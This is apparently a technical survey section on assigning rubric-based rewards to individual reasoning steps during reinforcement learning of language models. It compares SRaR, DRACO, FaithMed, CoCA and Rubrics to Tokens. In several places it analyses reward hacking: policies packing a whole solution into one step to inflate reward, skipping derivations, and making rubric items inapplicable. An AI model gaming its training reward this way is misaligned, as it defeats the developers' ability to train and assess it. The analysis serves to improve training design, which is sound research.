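A second language model can divide a response into steps according to meaning. Wang and colleagues advise against asking it to copy the response with step markers added, because the divisions vary between attempts and the model may change the text as it copies. An altered copy no longer matches the tokens that the policy wrote, so the training program can't reliably assign rewards to those tokens.

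In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026) avoid the copying. Their program splits the response into fragments at line breaks and the ends of sentences, then feeds them to the model in order. At each gap, the model generates only one token, to indicate whether a step marker belongs there, so it can't change the response. In the solution above, the model could keep "Expanding the left side gives" together with its equation, whatever the punctuation. It can't divide a fragment, so a sentence that performs two operations stays in one step.

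Aichberger and colleagues use this to turn failed solutions into new training data, so they segment only the failures and stop after ten steps. Reinforcement learning would have to segment every rollout. SRaR uses 1,024 rollouts per update, eight for each of 128 problems, which would require about 30,000 decisions at 30 fragments per rollout. The model can process many rollouts at once and reuse its computation for text it has already read, and Aichberger and colleagues suggest that a smaller model might suffice. The added computation therefore looks acceptable compared with that of generating the rollouts. The policy also loses direct control of the boundaries, although it could still drift towards a writing style that the second model segments in its favor.

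### Turns taken by an agent

An agent that uses tools works in separate turns. It writes a command or a block of code, the environment runs it and returns the output, and the agent continues. In DRACO, for example, each block of code is one step. The software that runs the agent records where each turn ends, so dividing the response doesn't require searching the text for boundaries. The environment's output isn't part of any step, since the policy didn't write it.

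Step boundaries seem cleaner for agents that work in turns than in mathematics, although Xie and colleagues list tool use among the tasks where they are "less clean". The steps may be very uneven, however. An agent can log in, fetch a list of requests and approve three payments in one block of code, or spend a turn on each. If one payment is wrong, the penalty for a single block also falls on the rest of the work in it. The policy still controls the size of its steps because it chooses when to submit its code, and in DRACO splitting one turn into two can change how the credit is shared.

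### What a bad cut does to training

Ding and colleagues compared three ways of dividing a response: cutting at entropy peaks, cutting into segments of equal length, and cutting at random positions at least ten tokens apart. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each method on problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A process reward model scored every segment, and the training program added the normalized score to the outcome advantage. The table gives accuracy on 500 test problems.

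| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO with no step scores | 61.2 |
| Step scores, cuts at entropy peaks | 64.4 |
| Step scores, segments of equal length | 29.8 |
| Step scores, random cuts | 2.4 |

Before this training, the model solved 49.8% of the problems when its prompt included four worked examples. Training with equal or random segments therefore seems to have weakened an ability the model already had. Ding and colleagues suggest that these segments mixed right and wrong work, so every score rewarded some mistakes or punished some good reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain GRPO mixes right and wrong work across the entire response and still reached 61.2%.

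An accuracy of 2.4% looks more like a collapse, in which the model stops producing usable answers. Ding and colleagues saw collapses from other causes too. When they trained a larger model on process scores alone, its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. When they normalized the scores differently, accuracy suddenly fell to almost zero from the sixth pass through the data. Training in their setup is evidently unstable, and bad cuts may have caused this collapse. The process reward model may also have given erratic scores to segments that ended in the middle of a formula.

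A rubric judge would probably do better, since it reads the whole response and only has to name a step. The experiment also doesn't test cuts at "Step" markers, which matter most for SRaR. Ding and colleagues argue that these markers generalize poorly when a model has not learned to write them at every stage of its reasoning, but SRaR trains the policy to write its headers, so the objection has little force there. The 3.2-point lead of entropy peaks over plain GRPO is weak evidence, since it amounts to 16 problems out of 500.

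Gwak and colleagues compared segmentations on a different task, which was to choose the best of five solutions to a problem. They averaged the entropy within each step and counted sudden jumps from one step to the next. The figures below are for a 7B thinking model on AIME 2025. The blank-line row averages three sets of samples, and each of the other rows uses one set.

| Where Gwak and colleagues cut | Accuracy when choosing the fewest jumps (%) | Accuracy when choosing the most jumps (%) |
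|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 53 | 27 |
| Words such as "But" and "Wait" | 47 | 37 |
| Every 2,048 tokens | 40 | 40 |

With the long windows, this measure stopped distinguishing between solutions, although Gwak and colleagues describe their findings as robust to the segmentation. The two accuracies were identical for all three models on all three benchmarks in that test. The likely reason is that a jump had to differ from the average change by more than three standard deviations, which is impossible with ten changes or fewer. A solution therefore needed at least 12 windows, or more than 22,528 tokens, to contain any jump. Most solutions presumably had none, which made the choice between them arbitrary. The test involved no training, but it shows how steps that are too coarse can eliminate a step-level signal.

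### Steps that hold too much

SRaR doesn't check that each step contains only one operation. Xie and colleagues show their trained model's three-step solution to an AIME 2025 problem, which asks for the number of ways to choose 8 of 16 chairs in a row so that nobody sits next to two other people, modulo 1,000. The first step restates the condition, the middle step contains all the counting, and the last step reduces 2,907 to 907. The reward for the middle step would therefore have to cover nearly everything that could go wrong.

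The average number of steps per response is also low on the test benchmarks. Xie and colleagues report 3.6 for AIME 2025, 3.0 for OlympiadBench and 1.6 for Minerva Math, a set of quantitative science problems. If every response has at least one step, an average of 1.6 means that at least 40% of the Minerva responses have only one. For those responses, a step reward is the same as a response-level reward.

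Xie and colleagues accept that a policy could pack several operations into one step, but argue that this would make the credit coarser without inflating the reward. That depends on how the program computes step rewards, because in one variant of SRaR the policy learned to put everything into a single step. Xie and colleagues propose a judge that checks whether each step is a single operation, or a penalty for steps that combine too many. The penalty would need something to offset it, since the policy could also avoid it by splitting one operation into several steps.

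Steps that mix two kinds of work cause a further problem for methods that treat each kind differently. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason about pictures. It separates steps that read something from the picture from steps that reason in words, and compares each step only with others in its group. To sort the steps, it replaces the picture with a blank image and measures how much less likely the text of each step becomes. A step that reads a length from a diagram and then uses it to calculate an area belongs in both groups, but the method has to put it in one.

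### Long thinking traces

Xie and colleagues trained their models with thinking mode switched off, and the solutions in their diagnostic study averaged 5.2 steps. With about six and a half usable rubric items per problem, a judge can apply an item to most of those steps. Thinking models write far more. The smaller model that Nie and colleagues started from, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 12,339 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, while SRaR limits responses to 8,192 tokens in training. Wang and colleagues describe such reasoning as having tens to hundreds of interdependent steps. If a response has 100 steps and each rubric item goes to one of them, more than 90 steps get no step reward. Dividing the response into longer steps would leave fewer of them without a reward, but each reward would then cover more unrelated work.

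Much of the text is also repetition. Belkhiter and colleagues found that, in solutions with right answers, thinking models first reached the answer about a third of the way through their steps on average, after which verification and concluding remarks became more common. A model might therefore multiply the two equations, write that the result may be wrong, multiply them again and later check the product. A rubric item about the multiplication would then fit several steps equally well.

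Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their headers may not carry over to free-form reasoning, and that SRaR is untested on it. Asking a thinking model for headers could change how it explores a problem. Headers did no harm with Qwen3-8B, but thinking was off, so that result is little evidence about thinking models. A second model could add markers without changing the reasoning, though this would require an extra pass over every long rollout. Headers would also fit easily in the short solution a thinking model writes after exploring. But step rewards confined to that solution would miss the exploration, where the model usually finds the answer or goes wrong.

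## Finding which step each rubric item refers to

Response-level methods need only the judge's verdicts, but step-wise methods must also assign each verdict to a step. This assignment can come from the same judge, from rules fixed before training, from a separately trained model, or from the policy's own predictions.

Even in a short solution, judges can disagree about which step a rubric item refers to. Suppose a policy answers the earlier problem, which asks for xy + 1/(xy), in three steps. Step 1 multiplies the two equations to get (x + 1/y)(y + 1/x) = 12. Step 2 expands the left side but drops the 2, writing xy + 1/(xy) = 12. Step 3 concludes that the value is 12. The table gives reasonable choices of step for the items in SRaR's rubric, leaving out the ANSWER item.

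| Rubric item, shortened | Verdict | Place, if the judge must give one number | Place, if it can name several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the equations to get 12 | Met | 1 | 1 |
| Expands the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy) | Not met | 2 | 2 |
| Subtracts the 2 to reach 10 | Not met | 3, 2 or −1 | 2 and 3 |
| PITFALL: loses the 2 | Met | 2 | 2 |
| BONUS: works from the expansion without solving for x or y | Arguably met | 0 | 1, 2 and 3 |

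The subtraction item has three defensible answers: step 3, where the subtraction belonged; step 2, where it became impossible; and −1, the code for "no relevant step", because the solution never subtracts anything.

### One judge reads the whole response

SRaR's judge, GPT-OSS-20B, receives the problem, the rubric, the response with its step headers, and the final answer. For each rubric item, it returns true or false and the number of the step "most closely associated with this item". That phrase is clear enough when the response meets the item, but when it doesn't, the prompt gives no rule for choosing between the step where something went wrong and the step where the right work should have been.

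In a check by two of the authors, the judge and the humans chose the same step for 80.7% of the items where both named a specific step. This figure leaves out disagreements about whether an item belongs to any step at all.

Naming the step adds only a few tokens to each of the judge's verdicts in SRaR. Xie and colleagues list the judge's overhead as a drawback even compared with response-level rubric methods, but RaR also needs a judge to read every rollout. This shared overhead is considerable, since 200 updates with 1,024 rollouts each require about 205,000 judge calls.

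DRACO's judge reads the agent's finished transcript and marks each rubric item as passed, failed or not applicable. It justifies each mark and lists the step or steps responsible. The training program then gives each listed step a quality score, the share of passes among the items it was listed for. A step not listed for any item gets the average score of the listed steps.

Gandhi and colleagues trace a real rollout with seven steps and five applicable rubric items. One of the two passed items refers to steps 1 to 6, and the other refers only to step 5. The three failed items refer to steps 4 and 6, steps 5 and 6, and steps 3 to 5, respectively.

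| Step | Passed items citing it | Failed items citing it | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 (average) |

The scores depend heavily on the item that cites six steps. It is the only item that cites steps 1 and 2, and it gives them the highest possible score. Without it, they would be uncited and inherit an average of about 0.08, and step 5 would have the best score in the rollout, at 0.33.

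Steps in DRACO usually have this little evidence. Half or more have at most one citation, and the mean is 1.95, so most cited steps get a score of exactly 0 or 1 from a single verdict. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the method only by the trained agent's task performance, which doesn't establish that credit reaches the right steps.

The frontier judge cost $1,607 for 100 updates with 96 rollouts each, or about 17 cents per rollout. This includes writing and merging the rubric items as well as scoring. When the policy model served as its own judge, the cost fell to $316, even though it scored every rollout three times.

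### Rules that fix the place in advance

A judge that sees only one step can't assign a verdict to the wrong step. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge to train small models that answer medical questions by searching for evidence. Its 15 rubric items are the same for every question and fall into five groups taken from evidence-based medicine: ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess.

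Fixed rules decide which groups apply to each turn:

- The first turn gets the "ask" items, which check that the model has formulated a clear clinical question.
- A turn that runs a search gets the "acquire" items, on finding relevant evidence.
- A turn that follows a successful search gets the "appraise" and "apply" items, on weighing the evidence and relating it to the patient.
- The turn that gives the answer gets the "assess" items, on reviewing the reasoning and the decision.

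A turn can fall under several rules. If the model searches, reads the results and searches again, the second turn gets the "acquire", "appraise" and "apply" items. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, receives the turn, the evidence retrieved just before it and the applicable items, and scores each item 1 or 0.

Gandhi and colleagues object that calling a judge at every step is expensive and ties the idea of a step to one kind of task. The second objection certainly applies here, since these rules make sense only for agents that search for evidence. It is less clear that the first does. FaithMed needs more calls than a method that judges the whole response at once, but each call covers only one turn and its evidence, so the total amount of text may not be much greater.

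The bigger limitation is that rules of this kind suit general items about types of action, not items like SRaR's, which describe the mathematics of one problem. A rule can match every search to the "acquire" items because the software can detect when the model searches. An item such as "Expands the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy)" has no fixed step to match in a free-form solution, because one solution might expand the product in step 2, another in step 4 and a third not at all.

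### A model trained to mark the relevant tokens

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) links each rubric item to tokens instead of steps. The rubric items are constraints on the response, such as starting with "My Answer:" or avoiding the word "ride". A program checks the mechanical constraints, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, checks the rest. A separate model, called a relevance discriminator, then takes the instruction, one constraint and the response as input, and gives every token a relevance score between 0 and 1. The training program multiplies these scores by +1 if the response meets the constraint and by −1 if it doesn't.

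The discriminator has to learn from violations as well as successes. To create violations, the researchers had a language model rewrite a good response so that it broke the constraint with as few changes as possible. They also generated responses without showing the model the constraint. A strong language model then marked the relevant passages, and the discriminator, built on a base model with 3 or 4 billion parameters, learned to reproduce those marks, including any mistakes the larger model made about which words matter.

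Running the discriminator took 117.9 of the 1,511.3 GPU-hours in one 500-update training run, so the run used 8.5% more GPU-hours than the same run without it. This doesn't include the one-time work of creating the training data and training the discriminator. The GPU time also grows with the number of constraints in the rubric, because the discriminator reads the response once for each constraint.

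Token scores work well in some of the printed examples. When a response contains the forbidden word "ride", the relevance scores peak at that word and its neighbors. When the constraint is to say that human emissions cause global warming and the response says the sun causes it, the scores are highest in the sentence about the sun. The scores work less well for a constraint to write everything in capitals, even though a simple program could find any lowercase words exactly. When a response has a few lowercase words, the discriminator marks every token as relevant, which attributes the violation to the capitalized words too.

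Most of these constraints concern wording, format, or a single claim. The item about expanding the product requires the discriminator to find the line that attempts the expansion, whatever notation the policy uses. *Rubrics to Tokens* doesn't test this kind of item.

### The policy's predictions with and without the item

Zhu and colleagues find the relevant tokens without an extra model. Their method, CoCA, gives the policy a rubric item and measures how much this changes the policy's predictions for each token of a response it has already written. If the item is unrelated to a token, the prediction for that token should hardly change.

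CoCA first gives each item a budget, the credit A_ij from the opening section, based on how the response compares with its group on that item. Suppose an item carries a quarter of the total weight and three of eight responses meet it. A response that meets it gets a budget of 0.25 × (1 − 0.375) = +0.156, and one that doesn't gets −0.094. The verdicts alone determine the budget and its sign.

CoCA then decides which tokens receive the budget. At each position t, let p be the policy's probabilities for the next token as usual, and q its probabilities when the item is also in the prompt. The relevance of the position is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

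$$d_t = \frac12\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)} + \frac12\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}, \qquad m(v)=\frac{p(v)+q(v)}{2}$$

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common.

In the flawed solution, the critical position comes right after "xy +" in step 2, where the policy wrote the 1 of 1/(xy) instead of a 2. Suppose the policy gave the 1 and the 2 a probability of 0.5 each. Adding the expansion item, which contains the correct expression, to the prompt might raise the probability of the 2 to 0.9, which gives a divergence of about 0.10. The divergence is 0 at positions where the item doesn't affect the prediction.

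CoCA converts these numbers into weights that average 1 over the T tokens of the response:

$$\omega_t = T\,\frac{e^{\beta d_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}e^{\beta d_s}}$$

The constant β controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the relevant tokens. Zhu and colleagues set it to 5 for medicine and 3 for science. With β = 5, the misplaced 1 gets about 1.7 times the weight of an unaffected token. No token can have more than 32 times the weight of another, so every token gets some of the credit.

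To save computation, CoCA does this only for the items with the largest budgets, positive or negative, and spreads the others evenly. If S_i is the set of selected items for response i, the advantage of token t is

$$\hat A_{i,t} = A_i + \sum_{j\in S_i}A_{ij}\,(\omega_{ij,t}-1)$$

Zhu and colleagues select two items, so each rollout needs at most two extra passes through the policy. The policy doesn't generate any text in these passes, so they take much less compute than producing the response.

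The response in the opening section had a budget of +0.25 for the rubric item it met and −0.25 for the item it missed, so its overall advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from it. Suppose the first half of that response has a weight of 1.5 for the met item and 0.5 for the missed item, and the second half has the reverse. CoCA then gives the first half an advantage of +0.25 and the second half −0.25.

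*CoRT* also rescores a finished response under a changed rubric, without a trained token scorer. According to Zhu and colleagues, it compares the probabilities of the tokens the policy wrote, while CoCA compares predictions for the whole vocabulary. It then turns the result into positive weights on the response's overall advantage, so every token keeps the sign of that advantage. In the example with two opposite budgets, the overall advantage is zero, so *CoRT* has nothing to redistribute.

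CoCA's relevance scores don't have to be perfect. Zhu and colleagues prove that irrelevant tokens get less of an item's credit than they would under an even spread if β is below 8Δ/b², where Δ is the difference between the average scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens and b is the gap between the lowest and highest scores. If Δ is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the limit is 3.2. The value of 5 used for medicine would then fall outside the guarantee, though it could still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Which tokens get the most weight does matter in practice, since performance dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens.

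Zhu and colleagues object that explicit attribution and trained relevance models add supervision and computation. This objection is fair for *Rubrics to Tokens*, which needs annotated examples and a second model, but weak for SRaR, whose judge has to read the response anyway. CoCA needs that judge too, and its extra passes probably take more computation than generating SRaR's step numbers. CoCA's real advantage is that it needs no step boundaries.

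### Missing steps

All of these methods have trouble when a response fails an item by leaving something out. SRaR's formulas make the consequences easy to calculate. Let d_k,i be the total reward from the items that the judge ties to step k of rollout i. A SUGGEST item adds a fixed amount if the response meets it and nothing if it doesn't. A PITFALL subtracts a fixed amount if the response makes the mistake. The training program then compares the step with the same-numbered step in other rollouts:

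$$\bar d_{k,i} = \frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k cover only the rollouts in which the judge linked at least one rubric item to step k. Other rollouts get no step reward for that step.

Xie and colleagues do not state what the program does with an item coded 0 or −1. The prompt allows both codes, but their definition of the judge's output allows only the numbers of actual steps. Taken literally, the formulas give such an item no effect, because no tokens belong to step 0 or step −1. A response would then get no reward for meeting a BONUS item that spans the whole solution, and no penalty for omitting a step.

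Suppose that in eight rollouts, any attempt at the expansion comes in step 2, and the expansion item is the only one the judge ties to that step. Four rollouts expand correctly, two try and fail, and two skip the expansion. The table gives the normalized reward for step 2.

| What the rollout does | Rollouts | Reward if the judge codes the omission −1 | Reward if the judge codes it 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
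| Expands correctly | 4 | +0.71 | +1 |
| Tries and fails | 2 | −1.41 | −1 |
| Skips the expansion | 2 | 0 | −1 |

With the code −1, a rollout scores higher by skipping the expansion than by getting it wrong. A PITFALL item would widen the gap, because only a rollout that attempts the expansion can lose the 2 points.

Skipping the expansion also earns as much step reward on average as attempting it, because the normalized rewards of the six attempts always add up to zero, whatever share of them succeed. The step reward therefore favors good expansions over bad ones but doesn't encourage the model to expand in the first place. Only the outcome reward can do that, and only if skipping leads to more wrong answers.

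In a miracle step, the policy skips the derivation and writes down the right answer. If the judge codes the missing derivation −1, SRaR gives the rollout the full outcome advantage and no penalty. RaR, which gives the whole response a single score, would at least lower the reward for every item the response missed. SRaR can therefore be weaker here than RaR, the method it is meant to improve on.

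The judge can close this gap by naming the step where the missing work belonged, but the prompt doesn't ask for that. The judge could also close the gap by accident. If a rollout skips the expansion and the judge assigns the avoided PITFALL to step 2, the rollout enters the comparison with a reward of 0 and gets a negative score. So whether an omission is penalized may depend on the step number the judge gives for an unrelated verdict.

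DRACO handles many omissions better, because a failed item lowers the reward of the whole rollout even if the judge cites no step for it. But an agent can still avoid an item by making it inapplicable. Gandhi and colleagues mention an item about reading every page of a list, which doesn't apply to an agent that never requested a list. If the task required the list, only a separate item about requesting it would catch the omission.

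FaithMed's rules assign some omissions to a specific turn. When a search has returned results, the next turn should appraise them, and the judge gives that turn a 0 if it doesn't. But if the model answers in its first turn without searching, only the "ask" and "assess" items apply, so it can't fail the items about finding and weighing evidence even though it did neither.

In an example of an omission from *Rubrics to Tokens*, the response must start with "My Answer:" but starts with "Answer:". The discriminator gives the entire response low scores, which don't clearly show which tokens are at fault. According to the paper, its normalization neutralizes a constraint that is uniformly irrelevant. But the normalization subtracts the response's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. If half the tokens score 0.01 and half score 0.02, they get the same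 normalized values as if they had scored 0.1 and 0.9. Unless the program treats such cases separately, the omission produces noise.

CoCA may do better here, because it takes into account what the policy could have written. Suppose a medical reply leaves out when to go to hospital. With the rubric item for this advice in the prompt, the policy should become more likely to add the advice at the start of a new sentence, or instead of ending the reply. The divergence would be high at those points, and the negative budget would make the words the policy chose there less likely. This follows from the formula, but the example Zhu and colleagues print does contain such advice.

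### Errors that appear in a later step

In the flawed solution, the policy makes its mistake in step 2, and the wrong answer appears in step 3. Whether step 3 is penalized too depends on which step the judge assigns the subtraction item to. Suppose four of eight rollouts are like this one, and the other four solve the problem correctly with the same three steps. If the judge always assigns the subtraction item to step 3, that step gets +1 in the correct rollouts and −1 in the flawed ones. The −1 is hard to justify, since the conclusion in step 3 follows from step 2.

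If the judge instead ties the unmet item to step 2, where the mistake occurred, step 3 of the flawed rollouts drops out of the comparison, leaving only the four correct rollouts. These all have the same reward, so their normalized reward is 0. Tying the item to the source of the error is fairer to the flawed rollouts, but in SRaR it means the correct ones get no credit for their subtraction.

DRACO's judge can cite both steps, which then both get a quality score of 0. This keeps step 3 in the calculation but penalizes it as much as the step that caused the error. A list of responsible steps doesn't distinguish the source of an error from its effects, but a judge could easily label them separately.

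Agents can go much longer before an error shows. An agent might read only the first page of a contact list in turn 3 and so fail to pay someone in turn 9. A judge with the whole transcript can trace the missed payment back to turn 3, but a judge that sees one turn at a time can't. It may find nothing wrong with turn 9 either, because the agent paid everyone on the list it had.

### Items that several steps meet together

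A policy may need several steps to meet one rubric item. SRaR's judge must either choose one of them, which then gets all the credit, or answer 0, in which case the formulas give credit to none. If a derivation takes three steps, the natural choice is the step that states the result, so the other two get no credit even though they contain most of the derivation.

DRACO avoids this choice, but it counts every citation in full, so an item that cites six steps affects each of them as much as an item that cites one step affects that step. This is how one broad item gave steps 1 and 2 of the seven-step rollout a perfect score. Dividing each verdict equally among the steps it cites would reduce the influence of broad items, but a step that contributed little would still get the same share as one that contributed a lot.

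### Mistakes that the policy corrects

Suppose the policy drops the 2 in step 2 and restores it in step 3. By the wording of SRaR's prompt, the response has both made the mistake in the PITFALL item and met the expansion item. The judge can link the PITFALL item to step 2 and the expansion item to step 3, which penalizes the mistake and rewards the correction.

This works only if the rubric has an item for the mistake. Most of SRaR's rubrics list only one or two mistakes, so many mistakes that the response later corrects will have no matching item, and the faulty step will get no penalty. A judge that can name several steps may even cite both the faulty step and the correction for the expansion item, since the response eventually met that item. The faulty step then shares the credit.

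FaithMed's judge avoids this problem because it scores each turn without access to later turns. A faulty turn gets a low score even if the model later corrects the mistake, and the turn with the correction gets its own score.

CoCA can give a mistake more positive credit than its correction. The finished response meets the expansion item, so the item's budget is positive if some other rollouts missed it. The divergence is highest where the item changes the policy's prediction most, which is where the policy wrote the wrong term. Once the policy has written that x · 1/x and 1/y · y are both 1, it predicts the 2 with or without the item, so the correction has a small divergence and gets less credit.

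The error arises because the divergence measures only the size of the change in prediction. Zhu and colleagues tried a signed measure, which gives less weight to a token that the item makes less likely. This would favor the correction over the mistake, but the signed measure performed much worse overall.

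## Turning verdicts into a reward for each step

Once the judge has tied each verdict to a step, the training program has to turn the verdicts into numbers. SRaR gives each type of rubric item a budget: 0.8 for SUGGEST items, −1.0 for PITFALL items and 1.0 for BONUS items. Items of the same type share the budget equally, so if a response meets item j, of type τ, the item is worth

$$\delta_j = \frac{R_\tau}{N_\tau}$$

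where R_τ is the budget and N_τ is the number of items of that type in the problem's rubric. An item that the response doesn't meet is worth 0. The raw reward of a step is the sum of these amounts over the items tied to it.

The rubric for the earlier problem about xy + 1/(xy) has three SUGGEST items worth 0.267 each, one PITFALL worth −1.0 and one BONUS worth 1.0. If a rollout multiplies the equations in step 1, drops the 2 in step 2 and concludes with 12 in step 3, its steps earn 0.267, −1.0 and 0. A correct rollout with the same layout earns 0.267 at each step, plus 1.0 for the BONUS if the judge assigns that item to a step.

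Fixed budgets prevent a long rubric from outweighing a short one, but some of the resulting weights are odd. A single BONUS item counts for more than all the SUGGEST items together, although Xie and colleagues describe BONUS items as optional. The penalty for a mistake also depends on how many others GPT-5 listed. Losing the 2 subtracts 1.0 when it is the only PITFALL (69% of the rubrics have just one), but would subtract 0.5 if the rubric listed a second.

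### What normalization keeps and discards

SRaR normalizes these raw amounts by the mean and standard deviation for the same step number and assigns the result to every token in the step. If only one rollout has an item at that step, its step reward is 0.

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group attempt the expansion in step 2, and the expansion item is the only one tied to that step. Seven succeed and earn 0.267, and one fails and earns 0. The mean is 0.233 and the standard deviation is 0.088, so the seven get (0.267 − 0.233)/0.088 = +0.38 and the eighth gets (0 − 0.233)/0.088 = −2.65.

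Now suppose the only item that varies is the PITFALL, so that the eighth rollout falls 1.0 behind the others. The mean and standard deviation grow in proportion, and the results are again +0.38 and −2.65. In general, if a share p of the rollouts earns the higher of two amounts, the normalized rewards are

$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \quad\text{and}\quad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Neither expression includes the gap between the amounts. So when only one item varies at a step, its budget has no effect, and a small omission is penalized as much as a serious mistake.

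Budgets matter once a step has three or more different amounts. Suppose four rollouts expand correctly, two start the expansion but abandon it, and two lose the 2. The table compares the actual PITFALL budget with a smaller one, assuming the judge ties the unmet expansion items to step 2.

| What the rollout does in step 2 | Rollouts | Step reward, PITFALL budget −1.0 | Step reward, PITFALL budget −0.2 |
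|---|---|---|---|
| Expands correctly | 4 | +0.74 | +0.93 |
| Abandons the expansion | 2 | +0.22 | −0.42 |
| Loses the 2 | 2 | −1.69 | −1.44 |

With SRaR's budget, the rollouts that abandon the expansion get a positive reward because the two heavy penalties bring the mean below zero. A smaller penalty for the PITFALL would make that reward negative.

Xie and colleagues argue that the division puts step rewards on the same scale as the outcome advantage and stops any one step from dominating the update. They prove that the average squared reward at each step number is 1, but the proof divides by the standard deviation, so it fails when all the rollouts tie and the average is 0. Giving every step the same scale also makes a trivial difference at one step count as much as a decisive one at another.

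Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for agents in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, using ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They estimated the value of actions and sorted groups of comparable actions into five bins by how much their values differed. When they divided the advantages by each group's own standard deviation, the typical advantage was about the same size in all five bins. When they used one scale for the whole batch, it rose with the difference in value. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026), a paper on image generation, also rejects separate scales for each step, because they would inflate noise in late steps where the reward hardly changes.

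In SRaR, judge errors are one source of such noise. If all eight rollouts expand correctly but the judge wrongly fails one, the reward for that rollout's step 2 drops from 0 to −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight.

### The collapse into a single step

Removing normalization altogether did much more harm. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the raw step rewards, average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks fell from 72.53% to 56.76%, well below the 67.26% from answer-only training. In their results, this variant did worse than the untrained model only on Minerva Math (49.26% against 55.51%), although they write that it did so on several benchmarks.

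The variant also stopped dividing its solutions into steps. The printed example is a problem about repeatedly replacing some of the numbers from 1 to 2004 with the remainder of their sum modulo 11. The model puts more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning under "### Step 1", including repeated checks and restatements, before giving the right answer.

Xie and colleagues blame rubric items that every rollout meets. Such an item adds the same amount to every rollout's reward at that step. Normalization removes this amount by subtracting the mean, but without normalization it remains as a positive reward.

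If every token in every rollout got the same bonus, the updates would cancel on average, because making one token more likely makes its alternatives less likely. The bonus favors a particular behavior only because its size depends on how headers divide the text into steps. In a correct three-step solution, each token gets 0.267 from the SUGGEST items. If the policy deletes two headers and puts the same text under one, all three items belong to that step and every token gets 0.8, three times as much.

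Policies trained with process reward models can shrink their solutions in a similar way. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report that one way their policies exploited such a model was by giving single-step responses. They countered this by computing the baseline over tokens instead of steps.

In SRaR, packing several operations into one step can still inflate the reward after normalization, contrary to Xie and colleagues' argument. Suppose seven rollouts solve the problem correctly in three steps, and the eighth writes the same solution under one header. Leaving aside the PITFALL and BONUS items, the seven earn 0.267 at step 1 and the eighth earns 0.8. After normalization, the eighth gets +2.65 on every token of its solution, while the seven get −0.38 on step 1, the multiplication. They get 0 on their other two steps, where they tie with each other.

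The full SRaR method still kept producing separate steps. The prompt can't explain this, because both versions were prompted to write several steps. Opening steps that only restate the problem may be part of the reason. If no rubric item belongs to step 1 in the ordinary rollouts, a lone rollout with everything in step 1 has no other rollout to be compared with at that step, so its step reward is 0.

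The ablation also removed the subtraction and the division together, so it does not show which part of normalization matters. Subtracting the mean is enough to cancel items that every rollout meets. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) offers a version of its method that subtracts the mean and skips the division, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues use the same approach on WebShop. A similar version of SRaR would preserve the size of the differences, and therefore the meaning of the budgets.

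### Comparing steps that share a number

Xie and colleagues interpret a positive step reward as a sign that the step is better than "the same step in other rollouts". But SRaR matches steps only by number, and the policy can give the same work different step numbers in different rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts multiply the equations correctly, but half later lose the 2 when expanding. Four rollouts multiply in step 1, while the other four restate the problem first and multiply in step 2. Each set of four has two correct and two faulty expansions.

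| Work done in step 2 | Rollouts | Raw reward | Normalized by step number | Normalized against the same operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expands correctly | 2 | 0.267 | +0.58 | +1 |
| Expands but loses the 2 | 2 | −1.0 | −1.73 | −1 |
| Multiplies the equations | 4 | 0.267 | +0.58 | 0 |

Comparing steps by number gives the multiplications credit for scoring higher than other rollouts' expansions. The multiplications should get no credit, since all eight rollouts multiply correctly. The correct expansions get too little credit, because the easy multiplications raise the mean.

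Solutions of different lengths cause another problem. If only two rollouts reach step 6 and their raw rewards differ at all, normalization gives one +1 and the other −1. Steps that occur only in the longest solutions therefore get strong rewards based on very little evidence. Those solutions may also be unusual, for example because the policy had to start over.

The rubric items could provide a better comparison, since they already identify the operation. Zhu and colleagues' CoCA compares rollouts on each item before deciding which tokens get the credit. SRaR could do the same by subtracting the group's average on an item from the amount each rollout earns on it, then adding the result to a step. In the table above, the multiplications would get 0 because every rollout meets that item. The solution written under one header would also lose its advantage. However, the judge would have to name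 a step for every unmet item so that the negative amount could be assigned to it. Xie and colleagues didn't include this version in their ablations.

### Comparing steps taken in a similar context

FaithMed, the method for medical questions, groups steps by what the model has just seen. Zhang and colleagues put the first turns of all rollouts for a question into one group. They compare each later turn with turns that followed similar search results. They judge this similarity by fuzzy text matching, with a threshold of 0.8. A third turn can be compared with a second turn if both respond to similar evidence.

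Turns in a group may still do different things. After reading the same evidence, one rollout may search again while another answers. The judge scores the search on "acquire" items and the answer on "assess" items, which differ in difficulty. In the paper's evaluation, the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 50.1% on "acquire" items but only 17.5% on "assess" items. With three items of each kind, a typical search would earn about 1.5 points from these items and a typical answer about 0.5, so comparing the two directly would encourage the model to keep searching.

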